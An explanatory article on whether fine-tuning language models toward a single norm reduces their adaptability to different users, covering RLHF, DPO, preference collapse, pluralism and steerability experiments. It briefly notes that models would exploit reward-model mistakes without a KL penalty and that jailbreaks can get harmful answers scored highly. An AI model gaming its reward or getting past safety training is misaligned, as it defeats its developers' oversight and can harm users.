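# Does fine-tuning language models toward one behavioural norm make them less adaptable to different users?

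## What is being standardised, and what would count as adapting to a user?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps a recognisable tone. Fine-tuning is the general term for this kind of further training.

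Post-training needs a norm for what a good answer looks like, and developers mostly use one norm for everybody. But users speak different dialects and hold different values, and some have needs that nobody considered during training. Whether using one norm makes the model worse at serving them depends on what "serving" means, and researchers have measured several quite different things by that name.

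### One request, from base model to assistant

Suppose somebody types: "Suggest a dinner I can cook on Friday."

A base model continues the text it is given. It might add a second sentence to the same message ("I have an oven but no blender"), or write replies from a cookery forum or the opening of a food blog. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete, whereas an assistant would carry it out. A University of New Mexico teaching page illustrates this by giving the base and assistant versions of one model the same message from someone overwhelmed at work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives another example. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the base model GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments.

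Their paper describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its three steps are still the usual way to explain post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A contractor writes a good answer to the dinner request, such as a recipe for roast chicken with potatoes. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable after that request. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. From that many examples, a model learns the general pattern of request and answer. It can also pick up whatever else the examples share, such as their length, politeness, variety of English and assumptions about what an ordinary dinner is.

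In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same request: the chicken, a lentil curry, a steak, a question about who is coming. A labeller hired by the developers ranks them (Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers between four and nine answers at a time). The developers use these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. The reward model's input does not identify the labeller, so if a vegan and a meat-eater rank the same answers in opposite orders, the developers fit the same set of scores to both rankings.

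The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because otherwise it would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Steps two and three together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If labellers tended to rank the chicken above the curry, the model becomes more likely to suggest chicken. The mathematics of reward optimization determines how much more likely, and whether the model still suggests the curry at all.

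Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves much the same result as RLHF with fewer components. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes it as training on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. DPO trains the model directly on the pair "chicken preferred, curry rejected". Both methods are forms of preference fine-tuning, meaning training on judgments about which of two answers is better.

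Developers now combine these pieces in various orders. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. To make preference pairs, the developers labelled a large model's answer as preferred and a small model's answer as rejected, so preference data need not come from human raters.

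### Where a single norm enters

A behavioural norm can enter a model through written guidelines. InstructGPT's labellers followed instructions written by the researchers, who also settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues count their own preferences among those the model learned. Such instructions have since grown into long public documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's Model Spec as a statement of intended behaviour to train toward and evaluate against. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* is the equivalent for Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to make synthetic training data and to rank responses. The open model family in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a final training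 stage called charter alignment.

Far fewer people write these texts than are affected by them. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed wording to the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave, and it changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

The choice of raters matters too. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The screening test favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which ought to help the model adapt to different users. It also favoured people who agreed with the researchers' labels, which probably has the opposite effect. Over 96% of the training data was in English. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and the first people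 on the customer waitlist were OpenAI employees.

The labels are then pooled. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second labeller would have chosen differently on roughly one comparison in four. To save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, and data of this kind can't distinguish a careless click from a real difference in values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that preference-based training implicitly fits the model to an average person and treats human variation as noise rather than signal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could prompt or fine-tune to represent them.

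Much of what post-training standardises is uncontroversial. Hardly anybody wants an assistant that responds to a request about dinner with three more requests about dinner. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note that narrowing is intended, since it makes good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare, but they worry that the same pressure can also make legitimate alternatives less likely.

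### Four meanings of "adaptable"

Dierking and colleagues give an example that separates two of the meanings. An assistant with no information about a user might suggest a recipe with animal products. If told that the user is vegan, it should switch to a vegan recipe.

Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify anything about the user or the view wanted. If a model's defaults mostly express one perspective and rarely any other, the model shows default collapse. Always proposing meat dishes would be a mild case. Defaults also include framing, such as treating the meatless version of a dish as the one that needs a label.

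The range of answers is a separate matter. A model asked a hundred times for a Friday dinner may suggest roast chicken every time, or it may suggest a hundred different dishes. If those hundred dishes all contain meat, the range is wide, but none of the default answers suits a vegan. A count of distinct answers can miss this because it depends on which differences the researcher decided to count.

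A model's response to "I'm vegan" tests its in-context steerability, which is its ability to adopt a perspective or match a person when the prompt describes them or gives examples. A steerable model leaves out the chicken, butter and honey and still suggests a proper dinner. Steerability loss occurs when training makes such instructions less effective, so that the user has to insist or never gets a vegan meal. Dierking and colleagues stress that neither default collapse nor steerability loss implies the other. For example, a model that suggests chicken every Friday unless told otherwise may still be excellent at planning vegan meals.

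A developer can choose a narrow default without intending the model to be rigid. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which it calls "overridable starting points". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise defines default behaviours as how the model behaves "absent other instructions". Businesses that build on Claude can adjust those defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits the business sets. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as it describes.

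A narrow default still burdens some users more than others. A user who eats everything can type one sentence and get a usable recipe, while a vegan has to know that the default can be changed and then ask. OpenAI sets defaults so that people can predict what the model will do without writing special instructions each time, which most helps those whom the default already suits. OpenAI also intends some defaults, such as tone and style, to shift with implicit cues, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only on explicit instruction. Implicit cues are important for adaptability because people seldom state their dialect or culture as they would a diet.

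The remaining meaning is equal accuracy across groups of users. Suppose two vegans ask where to get vitamin B12, one in standard American English and the other in Nigerian Pidgin. Both should get the same facts, namely that they need fortified foods or a supplement. The model has no perspective to adopt here, but it does have to adapt how it handles the question. This kind of failure is also harder for the user to correct. A vegan will notice at once if a recipe contains chicken, but may have no way of telling that an answer about B12 is wrong.

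### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values usually use definitions by Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a query *x*, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers *W(x)*. If a user asked what to cook for dinner on Friday,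 such a model would offer a roast, a fish dish, a vegetarian option and a vegan one.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts whichever perspective is specified. The model receives a query *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture, and its response must be consistent with *a*. For example, a model told that the user is vegan gives a single vegan recipe.

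Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would. Suppose 5% of a population would cook a vegan dinner on Friday. Then about 5% of the model's suggestions should be vegan when a user asks what to cook that night without giving any other details.

Each kind of pluralism has problems that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and too wide a range gives fringe positions a false balance. It also needs long replies, which are tiresome for someone who wanted one recipe. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism needs a named population, and it isn't obvious which one a general-purpose assistant should mirror. It suits simulation, such as testing a survey before giving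 it to people, but it serves individuals rather poorly, because a vegan who doesn't mention their diet gets a suitable dinner one time in twenty.

These definitions only partly match the four meanings of adaptability. Steerable pluralism is close to in-context steerability. Overton pluralism is about the content of a single default reply, and distributional pluralism is about the range of replies, weighted by how common each view is. None of the three requires equal accuracy for the two people asking about B12, so a model could satisfy them all and still answer one person less accurately than the other.

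### A question that evidence can decide

The question "Does fine-tuning toward one norm make models less adaptable?" is too vague to test. A testable version must specify a measure of adaptability, a comparison, and a group of people.

The natural comparison is with the base model, since it isolates what post-training changed, but a base model may not treat a prompt as a request. Given "I'm vegan, suggest a dinner", it may continue the text as a forum post, so a low score may reflect an inability to take requests rather than a failure to adapt to a vegan user. Comparing two fine-tuned models that differ only in the norm they learned avoids this problem, and can separate the effect of a particular norm from the effect of post-training in general. A third option is to compare the model with an ideal, such as equal accuracy for every dialect. This shows whether the model is good enough, but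 not why it falls short. If a model answers worse in Nigerian Pidgin, the cause may be how little Pidgin the pretraining text contained, and fine-tuning accounts only for whatever it added to the gap.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim about pluralism means little unless it specifies whose preferences define success: a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. They use a made-up case to show how averages can mislead. Two groups of equal size choose between two options, and 80% of one group but 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts that half of all people prefer A, which is correct for the population but badly wrong for each group. Dividing people into smaller groups reduces this risk but leaves fewer respondents in each. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish personalisation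 from pluralism, because predicting one user's tastes well doesn't show that a model represents the disagreements in a population.

The testable question is whether training a model toward one norm worsens a particular measure of adaptability, for a particular group of people, relative to a particular comparison. The answer can differ across measures, groups and comparisons, even for a single model. For example, post-training could lead a model to include meat in nine out of ten dinners it suggests when users state no dietary preference, yet still make it far better than its base model at suggesting a vegan dinner on request.

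## Why would training on pooled preferences favour a single answer?

Suppose 55% of raters prefer roast chicken as a suggestion for Friday's dinner and 45% prefer lentil curry. Under common training settings, the model that does best on the training objective when trained on their judgments suggests chicken almost every time, not just slightly more often than curry. This happens because of how training turns raters' choices into scores and then the scores into behaviour.

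### From votes to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Two answers with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. The gap between two rewards is the log odds of that preference, so the gap between chicken and curry is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

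Developers fit the rewards by choosing the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable. With enough data on this pair, the reward model learns the gap of 0.20. The split among raters can still be recovered at this stage, since anyone who knows the two rewards can calculate that 45% of raters prefer curry.

### From scores to behaviour

The reinforcement-learning step looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues write the objective, for a given prompt, as

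$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the same probability for the base model. (In practice the starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already.) $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's answers, so the first term is the average reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its base probability. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the base model rarely gave. A larger beta ($\beta$) makes this penalty count for less.

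Exactly one policy maximises the objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

The best policy, $\pi^{*}$, gives each answer its base probability multiplied by the exponential of beta times its reward, then divided by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^{*}$ shows that the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals a constant minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the result as a belief update in which the base model is the prior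 and the reward is the evidence. DPO also has $\pi^{*}$ as its target.

Comparing two answers makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}$$

For the two dinners, the last factor is $(0.55/0.45)^{\beta}$, the raters' odds for chicken raised to the power beta. If the base model finds the dishes equally likely, a beta of 1 gives chicken 55% of the time, which matches the raters' split. A beta of 10 raises chicken's share to about 88%. A beta of 50 raises it to over 99.9%, and curry appears about once in 23,000 replies. The table also includes two base models that already favour one dish.

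| Beta | Chicken's share if the base model gives it 50% | If the base model gives it 80% | If the base model gives it 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% | 65% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning works differently. If 55 of 100 contractors answered the same prompt with chicken and 45 with curry, the policy that best fits their answers would suggest chicken 55% of the time. It would always suggest one dish only if all 100 contractors had chosen it.

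### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, even a 51 to 49 split leads the model to give the majority's answer every time, because any probability given to the other answer lowers the average reward.

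*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and holds that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Xiao and colleagues attribute more of it to the penalty, because it carries the base model's biases into the trained model. Both accounts are right about the formula. Reward maximisation makes the policy concentrate on one answer, and the base model influences which answer that is and how fast this happens.

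The base model's influence explains the last two columns of the table. A beta of 1 leaves the raters' odds unchanged, but the model suggests chicken 83% of the time if the base model started at 80%, and 23% if it started at 20%. Tuning beta doesn't solve this. With a base model that starts at 20%, a beta of about 7.9 would match the raters' 55%. With one that starts at 80%, no positive beta can bring the probability down to 55%, because raising beta only makes chicken more likely. A developer also has to use the same beta for prompts whose base probabilities differ widely.

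The leanings can be far stronger than 80 to 20. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that one answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. This makes the finding hard to apply to the dinner example, because a model can recommend chicken in thousands of wordings. A user cares about the total probability of each dish, and those totals may be much less lopsided than the probabilities of two particular texts.

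Betas are often high in practice. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to a beta of 1,000. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally likely answers makes the better one about 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable in the optimal policy. They conclude that a model with little variety may be the correct solution to the problem that developers set, so better data or longer training would not restore the missing answers. Stopping early preserves some variety because the model has not reached the optimum, but training still moves it in that direction.

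Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between them at any beta. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of their runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. The optimal policy alone doesn't explain the runs that settled on 2, so chance events during training presumably add to the collapse.

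Using a different measure of distance in the penalty does not remove the problem. Xiao and colleagues show that the base model's bias survives under a family of alternatives, and GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence still tends to produce a single dominant answer at common settings. Changing the rewards does help. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust them so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally probable in the optimal policy. If both dinners passed the threshold, the model would suggest each half the time, which is more varied than the raters' preferences but doesn't reproduce them.

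### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues wanted the raters' own proportions back. Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability around:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is large for answers the model rarely gives, and its average is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The best policy now makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For the two dinners, the odds are $e^{0.20}$, or 55 to 45. The formula no longer includes the base model, so the result is the same whether the base model started at 50, 80 or 20%. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other penalty depending on the answer's probability has this property, except variants with the same optimum.

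*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) relates the two objectives by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards entropy, and the other rewards answers that are likely under the base model. If the first part has weight $h$ and the second has weight $c$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,c/h}\, e^{r/h}$. Standard RLHF sets both weights to $1/\beta$, so weakening the pull toward the base model also weakens the entropy reward, which is the only part that preserves variety. Preference matching sets $h$ to 1 and $c$ to 0.

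Dropping the base model also removes what kept the text readable. Most possible strings of words are nonsense, and a reward model trained on sensible answers may give nonsense either low or high scores. When Xiao and colleagues applied pure preference matching to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, its perplexity rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, piece by piece, and is usually low for fluent text. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that the base model gives a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

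This conditional version brought the trained model's preferences closer to the reward model's, but they still didn't match. Xiao and colleagues measured the divergence between the two over pairs of answers, where zero would be a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The outputs also had lower entropy than under standard RLHF, which is odd for a method built around an entropy bonus. The ideal solution would restore the 55 to 45 split, but these trained models were some way from it.

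Preference matching amounts to distributional pluralism, and it has the same weakness when a user wants a single suggestion for dinner. Suppose 55% of users prefer chicken, 45% prefer curry, and the model knows nothing about the user. Always suggesting chicken gives 55% of users the dish they prefer, while suggesting chicken 55% of the time and curry 45% of the time does so for only 50.5% (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). Matching is more clearly useful in an example from Xiao and colleagues, in which a restaurant chain is choosing a new dish and a model that exaggerates the majority's taste would be a poor guide to its customers. They call for matching only on questions with no single correct answer.

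### Hidden context and Borda count

A 55 to 45 split can come from two firm camps or from a population where everybody is nearly indifferent, and the reward gap is 0.20 in both cases. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the information missing from such scores. They define hidden context as anything that affects raters' judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are who the rater is and what aim the rater had in mind, such as being helpful or avoiding harm.

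Training on pooled preferences provably ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule, if the data is unlimited and every pair of answers appears equally often. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Borda count does not always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose the menu also includes a chickpea stew. The 55% of raters who like chicken best rank the dishes chicken, curry, stew. The other 45% are vegetarians and rank them curry, stew, chicken. Chicken beats each of the other dishes 55% of the time, so its average is 55%. Curry beats chicken 45% of the time and stew every time, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model will score curry highest, although most raters prefer chicken, and strong optimization will then remove chicken from the defaults. The winning answer can therefore depend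 on which other options the developers show raters.

Training on pooled preferences can leave a minority's preference with almost no effect on the model's answers, even when that minority has a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from low-income families. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant benefits the average student by 3.2 units, but it loses four comparisons out of five. At a beta of 10, starting from even odds, the optimal policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

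The score misses the students' need because Borda count uses only each person's ranking of the answers. A student may rank an answer that decides whether they can afford college only one place above an answer they find slightly better than the rest. This isn't always a fault, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that if disagreement amounts to the same kind of random noise for every answer, the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit. Otherwise the data may not contain enough information to recover that ranking, and they prove that no method can always recover it from comparisons with hidden context, however many there are. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under Borda count.

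Distributional preference learning uses a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, for instance a mean and a variance, so an answer that divides people gets a wider range than one everybody finds mediocre. It was tested on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without the model being told which was which. The method detected that the pooled labels mixed different aims. The answers' content explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% on the two combined.

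Developers can use the spread to be cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ranking answers by the low end of their score range cut this to 13% in the best variant, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This caution is useful when some raters consider an answer harmful. It does less for the student who needs the grant, because developers can tell from a wide range of scores that people disagree, but not which of them is asking.

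Pooling and optimization cause separate problems that compound. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that stronger optimization can amplify the way the learned reward already weights different people's preferences. Preference matching removes this amplification, but in the Pell Grant case the model would still mention the grant to only one student in five, at random.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

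Favouring one answer might be tolerable if it still served users well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far training can fall short of this. Their measure, distortion, is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

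In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows a personal Bradley-Terry rule when comparing two of them. A number $s$ sets how reliably choices follow utilities (they call it beta, but it has nothing to do with the strength of optimization). If each rater supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

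which is about 2.5 when $s$ is 5, and close to $s/2$ for larger values.

The proof uses a minority with much at stake. Let $s$ be 5, and suppose that 20% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority choose A over 99% of the time, but the majority care so little that they reject it only 62% of the time. Overall, A wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data don't favour it. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the alternatives.

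Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this minimum distortion. Instead of using a single score, it looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $s$ for large $s$, roughly twice the minimum, even when the model isn't required to stay close to the base model. Adding that requirement can make their distortion grow exponentially with $s$.

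The exponential result comes from an unusual arrangement in which two answers that the base model often gives are mostly compared with a third that it almost never gives. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons better than the rare ones between the two common answers, so it can rank those two in the wrong order. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to the worse of them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the answers that raters compare come from the base model itself, which is closer to how InstructGPT's developers collected their data. These results are all worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much satisfaction users of a typical chatbot lose.

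### When the prompt includes the user

Gölz and colleagues' benchmark is the best single mix of answers to serve to everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how far this can fall short of adapting answers to each type of user. Suppose half of all users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any fixed mix then has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that can distinguish the two kinds of user reaches 1.

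Brodkey and colleagues also tested a method that learns from pooled comparisons while taking group membership into account. On people's ratings of four coffees, its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. If group membership doesn't help predict taste, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than it would be without that information.

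The optimal policy can adapt in this way because its formula gives a separate distribution for each prompt $x$. Adding "I'm vegan" to the prompt changes the base probabilities and the rewards. Raters who eat meat can still see that curry answers a vegan's request better than roast chicken does. If 95% of them choose curry, the odds are 19 to 1, and a beta of 10 raises them to about six trillion to 1. The same training that removes curry from the default answers would therefore make it almost certain when the user says they are vegan.

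Preference collapse therefore doesn't imply that a model told more about its user will fail to adapt. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will adapt either, because it assumes that training can set the best distribution for each prompt independently. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and set aside how learning carries over between prompts. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding it for answering "suggest a dinner" with chicken could also make it adapt less when a user says "I'm vegan". Only experiments can settle whether this happens, and Dierking and colleagues ran some by training models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values.

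## Does training toward one view weaken a model's ability to express another?

In controlled experiments, training a model toward one view weakens its ability to express another, sometimes drastically. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a values question, such as planning over flexibility, and then instructed them to take the other side. Llama-3.1 followed instructions in both directions on 88% of the test questions before training, but on only about 1% afterwards. Further training on a related task restored the ability, so the first round had probably suppressed it more than erased it. But all of this training was narrow and used multiple-choice questions, and the models kept much more of the ability when they could answer in their own words.

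### How the experiment worked

The questions came from the benchmark *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote its 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, and research students checked them. Each question has two possible answers, one for each end, or pole, of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures: deference to hierarchy, individual freedom versus group loyalty, comfort with uncertainty, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint. Neither answer is wrong, so a model that can no longer give one of them has lost an answer that a user might reasonably want.

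One question about uncertainty is how detailed an itinerary the respondent would like for a trip. One answer is a preference for fixed dates, times and places, and the other is a preference for keeping plans open. Dierking and colleagues put such questions to a model in three ways.

| Prompt | What the model reads along with the question and the two answers | What the researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
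| Neutral | A request to answer from the perspective it would normally take | Which itinerary it chooses by default |
| Steering | A principle, such as preferring flexibility, and an order to follow it "without exception" | The open itinerary for this principle, and the fixed one for the opposite principle |
| Recognition | The same principle, and a request to pick the answer that fits it better, regardless of the model's own preference | The open itinerary for this principle, and the fixed one for the opposite principle |

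A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both principles, and as recognised only if it matches both correctly. The researchers showed the model the two answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities for the letters A and B, so a habit of picking the first option could not decide the result.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-4. All three were trained with SFT, GPT-4.1 mini also with DPO, and Llama-3.1 also with RLHF. Each run used 219 to 254 questions, and in the standard runs the favoured answer always came from the same pole. The researchers held out every question about work and family, plus a third of the questions on other topics, for testing. They also varied the strength of training by training for longer,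 raising beta, and mixing in labels that favoured the opposite pole.

### Defaults change first

Under SFT, all three models began choosing the trained answer on nearly every neutral test question early in their first pass through the data. This happened in all twelve runs, including those that trained a model against its original leaning.

Steerability took longer to disappear. In Llama-3.1 it fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, each using one question, and to 0.9% after three passes. When steering failed, the model gave the trained answer whichever principle it had been told to follow. Steerability fell faster when training opposed a clear leaning that Llama-3.1 had at the start.

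The effect extended to topics absent from training. On questions about work and family, the final Llama-3.1 models chose the trained kind of answer 99% of the time by default and were steerable on about 1% of questions. For example, a model trained to favour detailed holiday plans would also favour detailed plans at work, even when instructed to prefer flexibility. The models had therefore learned to favour one kind of answer across the whole benchmark, rather than simply memorising answers.

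Models lost much less steerability when they wrote their own answers. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, asked for a few sentences, and had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 fully took the requested side. When told to argue against its training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. Its written replies therefore still favoured the requested side on average after 1,314 updates, when it was steerable on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini showed a similar delay. In a sample of 75 written replies at each checkpoint, its steerability stayed high for most of training and declined at the last two checkpoints.

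Defaults carried over to prose more strongly. On a scale where 7 is the trained view, Llama-3.1's unprompted replies moved from 4.00 to 6.09, although its training included no written answers of this kind. The starting figure is balanced because it averages runs toward opposite poles. However, a forced choice can make a model look more one-sided than a user would find it. When Wang and colleagues gave 60 of their questions to GPT-4 without the options, about five-sixths of its replies presented both sides and favoured neither.

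### Preference fine-tuning and disagreement among raters

DPO showed the difference between a model's default and its steerability most clearly. Defaults collapsed almost completely at every beta tested, from 0.5 to 20, but steerability stayed above 80% at a beta of 0.5 and fell below 25% at 20. With gentle enough training, a model can therefore default to one view almost every time and still express another when asked.

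With RLHF, Llama-3.1's default answers shifted more at higher values of beta. The model chose the trained answer on 52% of neutral questions at a beta of 5, 69% at 20, and 92% at 1,000, where 50% would mean no shift. Multiple-choice steerability fell at every beta, and faster at higher ones.

The results are less clear for written answers. By the end of training, the model's average score for following steering instructions was 4.31 at a beta of 10 and 5.38 at a beta of 1,000, so the model was less steerable with the weaker KL penalty. But every version had scored about 6 early in training, which suggests that the length of training mattered more than beta. The design of the KL penalty may explain this. It constrained only the odds between the two listed answers, so nothing kept the rest of the model's output near its starting point. At a beta of 10, the probability that the model's next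 token would be A or B fell from more than 90% before training to 13% by the end. A model that has drifted this far may follow instructions badly for reasons unrelated to cultural values. Stronger optimization clearly reduced steerability under DPO, but the RLHF runs are weaker evidence of this effect.

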